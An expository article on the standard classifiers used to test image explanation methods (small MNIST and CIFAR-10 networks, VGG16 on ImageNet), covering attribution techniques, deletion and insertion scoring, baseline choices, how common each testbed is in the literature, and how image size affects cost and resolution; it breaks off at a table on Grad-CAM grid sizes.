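# Standard test classifiers for explanation methods: small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG16 on ImageNet

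## The test classifiers, the explainers and how explainers are scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. An explainer is a procedure that identifies which parts of the picture mattered for that label. It usually produces an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region an importance score and is displayed as colours over the image. Researchers who design explainers mostly test them on a few familiar classifiers: a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits or tiny photographs, and VGG16, a larger ready-made network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

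If such a network labels a handwritten digit "7", an explainer might colour the horizontal bar and the top of the slanting stroke red. Nobody can look up whether that is right, because the digit comes with a label but no list of the pixels the network uses. Another explainer might colour the empty space under the bar, where two more strokes would have made a 9, and that is a sensible answer too. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared three maps for the digit 3: a random one, one that covers the whole digit, and one that marks the horizontal bar together with the missing strokes on the left. They preferred the last because the digit's own pixels do not separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. But they also warned that a map need not match human intuition. It should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches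 what the classifier uses.

### The networks and the datasets

The classifiers here are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, which yields a new picture, a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets every negative value to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. After a few rounds of this, fully connected layers combine all the remaining values into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

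$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A testbed is a dataset and a classifier trained on it. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) used a typical small network for the MNIST digits, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 channels and one hidden layer of 128 units. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) had trained nearly the same network in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, along with a slightly deeper one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The layer list for the 2017 MNIST network implies 1.2 million weights, or 1.6 million if the convolutions pad the image's border.

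VGG16 is about a hundred times larger. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built a series of increasingly deep networks from 3×3 filters. VGG16 is their configuration D. It has 13 convolutional layers, five pooling layers and three fully connected layers. Of its 138 million parameters, about 103 million are in the first fully connected layer. Simonyan and Zisserman trained it on the 1.3 million training images of the 2012 ImageNet challenge and released the weights, which helps explain why so many later papers use it. Its top prediction was wrong on 24.4% to 27.0% of the validation images, depending on how the images were scaled and cropped.

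| Dataset | Image | Input values | Classes | Typical network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 2 convolutional layers, hidden layer of 128 units | 99.1% (Ancona and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 4 convolutional layers, hidden layer of 256 units | 80.5% (Ancona and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | VGG16: 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 74.4% on the first guess, 91.9% within five guesses (Simonyan and Zisserman, one test scale) |

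### Explainers that work backwards through the network

Most explainers either pass a signal back from the class score through the layers to the pixels, or alter the image and measure how the output changes.

A toy network with a single input shows how methods in the backward family differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$, the output is 1 and all of it is due to $x$, so one would expect an explainer to return 1.

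**Gradient.** *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel by the size of the derivative $|\partial S_c / \partial x_i|$, taking the largest of the three channel values for colour images. A large value means a small change in the pixel moves the class score a lot. In the toy network the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and the only input that matters gets a score of 0. This failure is usually called saturation.

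**Gradient × input.** The score is $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Ancona and colleagues explain the multiplication with two investments that grow into a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes more to the final sum, \$105,000 against \$10,000. Gradient × input still returns 0 in the toy network.

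**Guided backpropagation** computes the gradient but filters it at every ReLU. The signal passes back through a unit only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity* and found its pictures cleaner than those of an earlier backward method. It can miss pixels that count against a class.

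**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, for example a black one, to the real image:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The toy network's gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the rest, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

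**DeepLIFT.** *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gets a similar result in one backward pass. DeepLIFT runs a reference image through the network, records every unit's activation, and replaces the slope at each non-linear unit with $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. The contributions again sum to the total change in the output. For the toy network the answer is 1.

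**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity to share out. Each unit $k$ hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

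If a unit holds relevance 12 and its three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, they receive 8, 6 and −2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. LRP is a family of such rules, and Ancona and colleagues proved that a common member, ε-LRP, equals gradient × input when all the non-linear units are ReLUs. VGG16 and most small test networks meet that condition, so a comparison table for them can list the same method under both names.

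As Gevaert and colleagues describe it, Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In VGG16, the feature maps in this layer have 14×14 cells. Each cell covers 16×16 pixels of the image, so the enlarged map looks like a blurry patch.

### Explainers that alter the image

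**Occlusion** is the simplest of these. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of the image at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Ancona and colleagues set one pixel at a time to zero and score it by the drop in the class score, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$. They also tried grey squares of several sizes on a photograph, and only the larger squares gave maps centred on the main subject.

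Gevaert and colleagues describe the remaining three explainers. **LIME** divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels, and treats each patch as one feature. It blanks out random sets of patches and runs the classifier on each altered image. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the images closest to the original. A patch's coefficient in that formula is its importance.

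**KernelSHAP** is LIME with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. **DeepSHAP**, which belongs to the backward family, approximates the same values by running DeepLIFT against several reference images and averaging the results.

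### Why explainers need scores

A dozen explainers can give a dozen different maps for the same "7", and for a natural image there is no correct map to compare them with. More annotation would not solve this, because explainers can disagree even when the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because the smaller value alone determines the result. Shapley values give each input one half, because neither could have produced the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". This disagreement arises for a function of two inputs, whereas VGG16 has 138 million parameters and combines 150,528 input values for each photograph.

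One way to score an explanation map is to have people draw boxes around objects and check whether the map falls inside them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that a map marking the road outside a car's box would be penalised even if the road led the network to answer "car". The boxes test whether the map agrees with the person who drew them. Faithfulness has to be tested on the classifier itself, as in the deletion and insertion tests.

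### Deletion and insertion, step by step

A deletion test takes an image, a classifier and an attribution map, and runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by the importance that the map gives them.
2. Record the classifier's output for the class on the untouched image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed "nothing here" value, the baseline value, and record the output again.
4. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until the planned share of the image has gone.
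5. Plot the output against the share removed and take the area under the curve.

If the map picked out pixels that the classifier relies on, the output falls early and the area is small. This order is most-relevant-first. In the opposite order, least-relevant-first, the pixels at the bottom of the ranking go first. A good map then keeps the output high for a long time, and a large area is the better result. Gevaert and colleagues write the two areas as averages over $L$ steps:

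$$\mathrm{Del}_{\mathrm{most}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_k)_c \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Del}_{\mathrm{least}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_{-k})_c$$

Here $m(\cdot)_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$, $x_k$ is the image without its $k$ most important pixels, and $x_{-k}$ is the image without its $k$ least important ones.

For example, an image might have five pixels, A, B, C, D and E, that add 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0 to the class score, so that the full image scores 10 and a blank one scores 0. Map P ranks the pixels correctly, as A, B, C, D, E. Map Q ranks them B, D, A, C, E.

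| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average over steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map P, most relevant first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Map Q, most relevant first | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Map P, least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Map Q, least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5.2 |

Map P does better in both orders. The calculation uses only the ranking of the pixels, so a map that gave pixel A a hundred times the importance of pixel B would get the same 1.6 as one that gave A only slightly more. The example is also an easier case than a real network, because its pixels' contributions simply add up. If A and B were each enough to keep the score at 10, removing A alone would change nothing, and the curve would not show how much A matters until B was removed too.

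Petsiuk and colleagues proposed insertion together with their form of deletion. Insertion starts from an empty picture, adds the real pixels in order of importance and records how the classifier's score rises, so a large area under the curve is good. If both tests run through all the pixels and use the same baseline value, inserting the most relevant pixels first produces the same pictures as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the common interpretation that an explanation is faithful if it has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

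Deletion and insertion scores can still disagree. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the early steps of deletion stay close to the real image and reward a sharp map that highlights a few decisive spots, while insertion starts from a black image, far from any photograph, and rewards a map that spreads importance more widely, which brings in useful secondary detail. The paper prefers deletion for that reason. It also notes that its own explainer does best on deletion, so the preference is not disinterested.

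Published versions of the deletion test differ in almost every setting:

- Petsiuk and colleagues delete the whole image and record the softmax probability.
- Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% of the pixels and record the logit.
- Samek and colleagues replace 100 squares of 9×9 pixels with random values, 15.7% of the image, and report the area *over* the curve, so that larger is better. On the five-pixel example their formula gives map P 7.0 and map Q 6.0.
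- Shrikumar and colleagues erase up to 157 of MNIST's 784 pixels, chosen to turn one digit into another, and measure the shift in the odds between the two classes.

A score from one of these papers therefore cannot sit beside a score from another.

### What a removed pixel becomes

The baseline value is the least neutral of these settings. A standard network needs a value for every pixel, so a removed pixel must be given a replacement value. Many papers use zero, which does not always represent the same colour. In Shrikumar and colleagues' MNIST data, zero is the black background. Ancona and colleagues rescale the digits so that the background is −1 and the stroke is 1, which makes zero a middle grey. Gevaert and colleagues standardise their data, so zero is the dataset's average pixel value.

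If the baseline value is black, deleting a background pixel from the "7" doesn't change the image. Deleting the empty space that separates a 7 from a 9 therefore cannot lower the output, and a map that marks this space loses points even if the network depends on it. With a grey baseline value, the same deletion turns a black pixel grey, which may well change the output.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacement values for insertion and deletion. They start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because when they inserted pixels on a plain canvas, the classifier could label an oval region a balloon. For deletion they use a constant value, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Gevaert and colleagues list random values as another option. These destroy the pixel's information more thoroughly, but they add fine-grained noise that was absent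 from the training data.

Sundararajan and colleagues had raised that last point as a general objection. The output may drop after a deletion because the map found the right pixels, or only because the network has never seen a picture so damaged. They report that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of a damaged image, a faulty network and a faulty explainer, so they argued from axioms instead. Gevaert and colleagues respond with their limit of 15%, which keeps the pictures closer to real ones and reduces the problem without removing it.

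### What a score belongs to

Papers usually treat the score as a property of the explainer that would hold for other classifiers. Some results fit that reading. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four explainers on ImageNet with VGG16 and with ResNet50, a newer and deeper network. One was their own RISE, which averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the classifier's output. RISE ranked first on both networks and in both tests, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and sliding-window occlusion, in that order.

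The scores themselves depended on the network. All four explainers had better insertion scores on ResNet50 but better deletion scores on VGG16. Samek and colleagues found a similar dependence on CIFAR-10, where deletion scores rose with the network's accuracy during training. They wrote that "a random classifier will provide random heatmaps".

The ranking also changes in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which gives insertion scores for the same explainers on three datasets. ε-LRP scores higher than LIME on MNIST (0.976 to 0.807) and CIFAR-10 (0.56 to 0.41), but LIME scores higher on ImageNet (0.34 to 0.28). The reversal is weak, because the spreads around the two ImageNet scores are 0.25 and 0.19. A testbed may also lack the problem that an explainer was designed to fix. Integrated gradients is meant to address saturation, but Shrikumar and colleagues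 found that it did about as well as plain gradient × input on MNIST and concluded that saturation is probably uncommon there. If so, a tie on MNIST is little guide to how the two methods would compare on a network in which saturation is common.

An explainer's high score on a small digit classifier or on VGG16 could be due to the explainer, the testbed, or the combination of the two.

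## How these testbeds became common in published work

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* tests explainers on a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, and on VGG16 for ImageNet. It gives popularity as a reason, describing the three datasets as "the most utilized" and the networks as the models most used in the literature. Counts of published work support the claim about datasets better than the claim about VGG16.

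### Counts of datasets and networks

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the datasets and networks used in 15 earlier papers. Twelve used the full ImageNet dataset, two used MNIST and two used CIFAR-10. None used all three. Four papers used VGG16, three with full ImageNet and one with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version. Four also used ResNet50, and seven used at least one of ResNet50 and the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34.

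Eight of the fifteen papers, published between 2014 and 2017, introduced the explainers that Duan and colleagues later compared. Two of these eight used VGG16 and none used a ResNet. The other seven papers appeared between 2019 and 2023. All seven used a ResNet, and two also used VGG16. On this evidence, ImageNet was the default dataset throughout, while VGG16 was one of several common networks and had become less common than ResNets by 2019.

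Fifteen papers are a small sample, and Duan and colleagues chose them to show how much experimental settings varied. The list omits the RISE paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, which used both VGG16 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. If it were added, VGG16 and ResNet50 would each appear in five of 16 papers. Five rows describe the networks only in general terms, such as "2 CNNs" (convolutional neural networks).

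Larger reviews cover neighbouring fields. Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2024), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, catalogued 542 techniques for visually inspecting machine-learning models, with data up to September 2023. MNIST was the most frequent dataset, appearing in 57 articles, or about one in ten. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on interactive tools of this kind and found that ImageNet was the most common dataset by a small margin. For networks, the closest to a systematic count is *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments in which people used attribution maps. ResNets were twice as common as VGG networks in those experiments.

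| Count | Works covered | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 15 papers on explainers for images | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Subramonyam and Hullman | 52 papers on interactive tools | 6 | 7 | 9 | – | – |
| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues | 542 visualisation techniques | 57 | 31 (with CIFAR-100) | 29 | – | – |
| *How explainable AI affects human performance* | experiments with human users | – | – | – | 20.6% | 42.6% |

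MNIST's lead among the 542 techniques probably arises because many of them plot or cluster whole datasets rather than explain single predictions. After ImageNet, the next most frequent datasets were tables of wine and iris measurements.

The small datasets also influenced the design of some scores. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 earlier studies that evaluated explainers, all of them on images. They criticise the field for using only a few datasets, some of them toys, and a few network designs. They also note that three common scores for a map's conciseness were first presented on MNIST or CIFAR-10. All three treat each pixel separately, which Klein and colleagues suspect works less well on larger images.

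These counts cannot show whether the choice of testbed altered a conclusion. A paper that ranked five explainers on VGG16 alone is counted the same way whether its ranking would have held or reversed on ResNet50. Finding out requires running the same explainers on both networks, as Duan and colleagues and Klein and colleagues did on their own selections.

### From separate testbeds to a standard set

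The founding papers used different testbeds. Simonyan and colleagues tested the gradient method in 2013 on ImageNet with an earlier convolutional network. VGG16 did not exist until the following year, when Simonyan and one of those colleagues, Zisserman, built it. Duan and colleagues list VGG16 as appearing in a 2016 paper on gradient × input, with Tiny ImageNet; in the 2017 paper on Grad-CAM, beside the older network AlexNet; and in the 2018 paper on RISE. Integrated gradients, however, was first tested on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network of VGG16's generation.

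MNIST and CIFAR-10 came into use through different papers. Bach and colleagues tested LRP on MNIST, ImageNet and another set of photographs. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST and DNA sequences, but not on natural photographs. CIFAR-10 appears in only one of the eight founding papers, the one on guided backpropagation, and that paper was mainly about designing a simpler network.

Papers that compared several explainers brought these datasets together. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues used small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a pretrained Inception V3 instead of VGG16 for ImageNet. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) comes close to the full set of standard classifiers. It compares a new explainer with ten others on all three datasets, using a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained VGG16 for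 ImageNet, but its MNIST network consists of five fully connected layers. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so the paper reports no MNIST results for it.

Other papers used only part of the set or substituted other networks. *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) left out CIFAR-10. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) left out MNIST and used a ResNet even for the small CIFAR-10 images. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) used LeNet, an early, small digit-recognition network, and ResNet18.

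| Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | 2 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | Inception V3 |
| *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* | 2 convolutional layers | 2 convolutional layers | VGG16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | simple convolutional network | – | VGG19, ResNet50 |
| *Don't Lie to Me!* | 5 fully connected layers | 3 convolutional layers | VGG16 |
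| *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* | – | ResNet50 | VGG16, ResNet50 |
| *From Flexibility to Manipulation* | LeNet | – | ResNet18 |

Only one of the six papers uses this exact combination of networks and datasets. Papers that test on VGG16 do not always use ImageNet. For example, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) trained a modified VGG16 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and used a two-layer convolutional network for MNIST.

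### Why researchers chose them

Free pretrained weights are the best-documented reason for using VGG16. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) used VGG16, Inception V3 and ResNet50 with pretrained ImageNet weights, and said this avoided overfitting, skewed training data, difficulty choosing a model and the need for GPUs for training. Such weights also let *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) compare explainers on 9,600 ImageNet images without training a classifier. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) explained pretrained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 on ImageNet, then trained the same networks further on pictures of cats and dogs and on photographs of museum pieces.

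Researchers stayed with ImageNet because free pretrained weights let them skip training. But the libraries that supply VGG16 also supply other models, such as ResNet50, so free weights do not explain a preference for VGG16, and they made it easy to switch.

Cost is a reason for the small networks. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* scored explanations for 1,000 images from MNIST but only 100 from ImageNet, because the larger images needed more computation. *Don't Lie to Me!* reports how long each explainer took on one graphics processor:

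| Explainer | 500 MNIST images | 500 CIFAR-10 images | 100 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 s | 0.16 s | 0.36 s |
| Integrated gradients | 1.77 s | 7.19 s | 8.39 s |
| RISE | 2.26 s | 20.5 s | 1,215 s |
| EVA (the paper's own) | 1.29 s | 12.7 s | 6,454 s |

The gradient took about 45 times as long per image on ImageNet as on MNIST, and RISE took about 2,700 times as long. The time saved on MNIST therefore matters most to researchers studying explainers that run the classifier thousands of times.

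Network size also limited what EVA could do. The method computes guaranteed bounds on how far a classifier's outputs can move when pixels change. The tightest bounds were practical only on MNIST. EVA used looser bounds on CIFAR-10, and on VGG16 it had to estimate the bounds up to the next-to-last layer by random sampling, which gave up the guarantee. A method of this kind can be demonstrated in full only on a small network. Saving computation is a poor explanation for the choice of VGG16, however, because that network is large.

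Software packages and tutorials made some networks easy to choose. Zhang and colleagues took their MNIST network from a tutorial for PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and their pretrained VGG and ResNet networks from its companion package, Torchvision. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) calls VGG16 and ResNet50 "commonly adopted" and uses trained copies from TorchRay, a package of explainers. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, surveyed 17 toolkits that can score explanations. Eleven supported images, more than any other kind of data. The most popular by users' ratings was Captum, which is built for PyTorch, so its users could easily load Torchvision's networks.

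The same survey found few ready-made alternatives to the usual photographs and digits. Only five of the 17 toolkits came with datasets for which the correct explanation is known, and only one of those five covered images.

Several papers cite comparability with earlier work as a goal. *X-SHIELD* (2024) chose its datasets partly because two earlier papers had used them to test explanations. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* followed an earlier paper down to the number of ImageNet images, 2,000. Conversely, *c-Eval* (2019) moved its CIFAR-10 results to an appendix, citing the lack of any known earlier evaluation of explanations on that dataset, although Ancona and colleagues had compared explainers on it in 2017. Subramonyam and Hullman also found that many authors implied that well-known datasets strengthened their work. All this is evidence of what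 authors wanted, but only the review reports could settle whether reviewers demanded the familiar datasets.

Familiar images also suit a field that long relied on judging explanations by eye. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, most of them from 2016 to 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few example explanations, though that share was falling. Digits are easy to judge this way. *Don't Lie to Me!* includes a map of what would turn a 4 into a 9, with red marking the places where a stroke should be added. Any reader can check whether the red closes the top of the 4, while checking a similar map for two breeds of dog would require knowledge of dogs.

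CIFAR-10 does not share this advantage. *Responsibility* (2022) ran its automated tests on CIFAR-10 but rejected the dataset for its study with human participants because the resolution was too low for non-experts. CIFAR-10 must have become standard for other reasons, such as that it needs little compute and earlier papers had used it.

VGG16's plain stack of layers may have helped too, since backward explainers need a rule for every kind of layer the signal passes through. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information. Duan and colleagues left transformers out of their comparison because most explainers were designed for convolutional networks and could not be applied directly. Klein and colleagues included transformers but had to switch LRP to a different rule for them. These cases show why researchers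 stayed with convolutional networks in general, but they are weaker evidence about VGG16 in particular, because most explainers also ran on ResNets.

### Practice since 2024

The two large comparisons of 2024 kept ImageNet but did not use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or VGG16. Duan and colleagues tested six convolutional networks, including two ResNets and VGG19 (a slightly deeper version of VGG16), on satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet. For ordinary images, Klein and colleagues used ResNet50, the compact convolutional network EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite images.

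The older datasets remained in use. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a January 2025 review, lists CIFAR-10 and ImageNet among the most widely used datasets for concept-based explainers, which explain a prediction using features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The other datasets on its list are a collection of bird photographs, a collection of scenes and CIFAR-100, but MNIST is not included.

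VGG16 was still in use in October 2026, twelve years after its release. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) tested a new explainer and eight existing ones on VGG16, ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer. One of the eight ran only on the three convolutional networks, because Møller and colleagues could find no version of it for transformers. A single paper cannot show how common VGG16 still is, but this one used it alongside three other networks, whereas *Interpreting Interpretations* had used only VGG16 in 2020. The data had changed much less. All four networks came with weights pretrained on ImageNet, from the public library Timm, and the 1,000 test images also came from ImageNet.

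## What image size changes

A photograph cropped to 224×224 for VGG16 has 50,176 pixels, 64 times as many as an MNIST digit and 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. The difference affects which explanation methods are practical to run, how detailed their maps are, and how stable some of the scores are.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, and runs needed to hide each one once | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
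| Runs for exact Shapley values, one feature per pixel | about $10^{236}$ | about $10^{308}$ | about $10^{15,104}$ |
| Pixels in a 15% deletion | 118 | 154 | 7,526 |
| Pixels per superpixel, with 100 superpixels | 8 | 10 | 502 |

### The cost of hiding pixels

The simplest form of occlusion hides one pixel at a time, so it runs the classifier once for each pixel. Each run also takes more arithmetic on a larger network. Based on the layer lists, VGG16 needs about 15.5 billion multiplications for one photograph, while the MNIST network of Ancona and colleagues needs 12 to 16 million for one digit. Hiding every pixel of a digit in turn therefore takes less arithmetic than running VGG16 once. Hiding every pixel of a photograph takes at least 60,000 times as much arithmetic as doing so for a digit.

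Researchers usually avoid running the network so many times by hiding squares instead of single pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, moved a 16×16 square across the image in steps of eight pixels. On a 224×224 photograph this takes 729 runs, slightly fewer than hiding each pixel of an MNIST digit in turn. But occlusion then tests single pixels on MNIST and 16×16 squares on ImageNet, so its results on the two datasets come from different procedures.

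A fixed budget of model runs can also exclude an explainer. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) introduced two approximations to Shapley values and compared explainers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at four runs per pixel, or roughly 3,000 to 4,000 runs per image. L-Shapley needed nearly 16,000 runs when each pixel was a separate feature, so the paper left it out of its own image comparison. On a 224×224 photograph, four runs per pixel would come to 200,704 runs.

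### Reference values that only small images allow

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute at all three image sizes. The calculation needs the classifier's output for every subset of the features (*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, 2019), and $N$ features have $2^N$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, puts the practical limit at about 20 features, which already requires more than a million runs of the classifier.

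Small images do make Shapley values easier to estimate closely. The usual method averages over a random sample of the orders in which the pixels could be added. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so 1,000 orders leave about a thirtieth of the error of one. Each order takes 785 runs of the classifier for a digit and 50,177 for a photograph. On hardware that performs ten trillion multiplications a second, 1,000 orders would take about one second for a digit on the small MNIST network and about 22 hours for a photograph on VGG16, so a researcher could check a fast explanation method against near-exact values on thousands of digits but very few photographs.

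The alternative is to reduce the number of features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) divided ImageNet photographs into a 4×4 grid, which gives 16 features and 65,536 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all. At 224×224, each block measures 56×56 pixels and can contain a dog's entire head. The same grid on an MNIST digit would have 7×7-pixel blocks.

*HarsanyiNet* (2023) checked its Shapley values on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by picking 12 variables per image, computing exact values for those and leaving all the others unmasked. This needs only 4,096 subsets, but it measures what the 12 variables add when the rest of the image is already present, which is not the same as their share in the full calculation. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which trains a network to estimate weighted Shapley values quickly, calls true reference values impractical for high-dimensional datasets.

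Exact reference values matter because fast estimates can be poor even with very few features. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) built toy shapes of 16 points each, trained a classifier to tell an X from an I, and computed exact Shapley values for 100 shapes. It then used rank correlation to measure how well faster methods reproduced the order of the points. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

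| Method | Runs per shape | Rank correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 65,538 | 1 |
| Random sampling | 32,000 | 0.95 |
| The paper's own approximation | 512 | 0.69 |
| Random sampling | 512 | 0.54 |
| Hiding one point at a time | 17 | 0.32 |

The features here are points in space rather than pixels, and the figure for occlusion is low partly because occlusion measures something different, the effect of removing a point from an otherwise complete shape. But 512 runs came to 32 per feature, far more than anyone uses per pixel on a photograph.

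### Pixels and superpixels

A deletion test that removes 15% of the image removes 118 pixels from an MNIST digit and 7,526 from an ImageNet photograph. Removing the photograph's pixels one at a time would take 7,526 runs, so Gevaert and colleagues suggest a fixed number of equal steps for large images. With 100 steps, each step removes about one pixel from the digit and 75 from the photograph. The order of the pixels within each batch of 75 doesn't affect the score, so the test measures pixel rankings less finely on the photograph, even though it removes the same percentage of each image.

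Gevaert and colleagues also used Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), a deletion test that removes whole superpixels, ranked by the average importance of their pixels. They divided every image into about 100 superpixels. On MNIST, each holds about eight pixels, roughly a short piece of a pen stroke, so explaining by region is nearly the same as explaining by pixel. On ImageNet, each holds about 500, so an explainer that finds a few decisive pixels can do well on ordinary deletion and badly on IROF, while one that finds the right regions can do the opposite. Consistent with this, deletion and IROF scores agreed more closely on the small images than on the large ones.

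The separation on photographs is only partial, however. In a trial on 64 ImageNet images, Gevaert and colleagues still found strong correlations between deletion and IROF. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions, beat the finer-grained DeepSHAP on most scores but clearly lost to it on IROF, even though IROF is the region-based score.

Explainers that use superpixels as features have a further difficulty with large images, because someone has to choose the superpixels. Klein and colleagues found that the results of LIME and KernelSHAP depended strongly on this choice and that tuning it for individual images took a great deal of time. Over 11 faithfulness scores, LIME's average rank was 14.7 out of 17 explainers on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. KernelSHAP's average ranks were 14.3 and 7.0. Klein and colleagues advise against using either method on high-dimensional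 data. The image and point-cloud tests also used different networks and types of data, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

### The grain of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM can distinguish only as many places in an image as the last convolutional layer has cells. The number of cells depends on how many times the network shrinks the image before that layer.

| Network | Input | Last convolutional grid | Pixels per cell |
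|---|---|---|---|
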